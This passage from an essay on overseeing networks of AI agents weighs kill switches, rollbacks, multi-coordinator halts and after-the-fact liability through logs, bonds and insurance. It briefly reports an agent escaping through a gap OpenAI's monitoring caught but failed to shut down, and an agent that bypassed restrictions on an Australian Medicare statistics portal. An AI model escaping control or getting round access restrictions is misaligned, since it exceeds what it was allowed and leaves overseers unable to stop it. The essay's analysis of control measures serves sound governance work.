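
A reasonable compromise would let any one coordinator slow agents down but require two to stop them. Coordinators that used the same AI model to detect faults would tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them would be much weaker evidence of a fault.

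Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that some emergency measures would work for agents. A kill switch requires someone to specify in advance what should trigger it, which is often impossible for agents that act on their own in new situations. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, requires that state to be safe, and an agent may already have done something irreversible. The researchers also criticise the assumptions in the EU's AI Act that people can follow agents' actions in real time and that halting or reversing those actions is technically feasible.

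The doubt about kill switches is justified for triggers that describe a particular kind of misbehaviour, but less convincing for triggers that measure a total. A relay that sheds load when frequency drops works whatever caused the drop, and a limit on total spending would work the same way. OpenAI's monitoring in September also caught an escape through a gap that the company had not closed, but the shutdown failed. The doubt about rollbacks is harder to answer, because nobody can recall a leaked file. A marketplace could at least hold payments for an hour so that a halt could still cancel them.

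Supervising only after the fact avoids the dangers of central authority, since there is no switch for anyone to capture. Tomašev and colleagues describe most of the parts such a system would need, although they propose using them alongside real-time controls. Agents' actions would go into a log that nobody can alter. The law could treat a group of agents as it treats a company, so that victims would not have to prove which agent was at fault. Owners would deposit a bond before their agents took on risky work and would forfeit it if an agent proved malicious or negligent. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents. If a culprit can't pay, the bond helps only up to the amount deposited.

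Its weakness is that investigators may learn of a fault late. In June 2026 an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, so the delay may have done little harm. But a fault that grew by a fifth every five seconds could mislead thousands of agents in little more than three minutes. A penalty three months later would come too late to help anyone who had relied on those agents.
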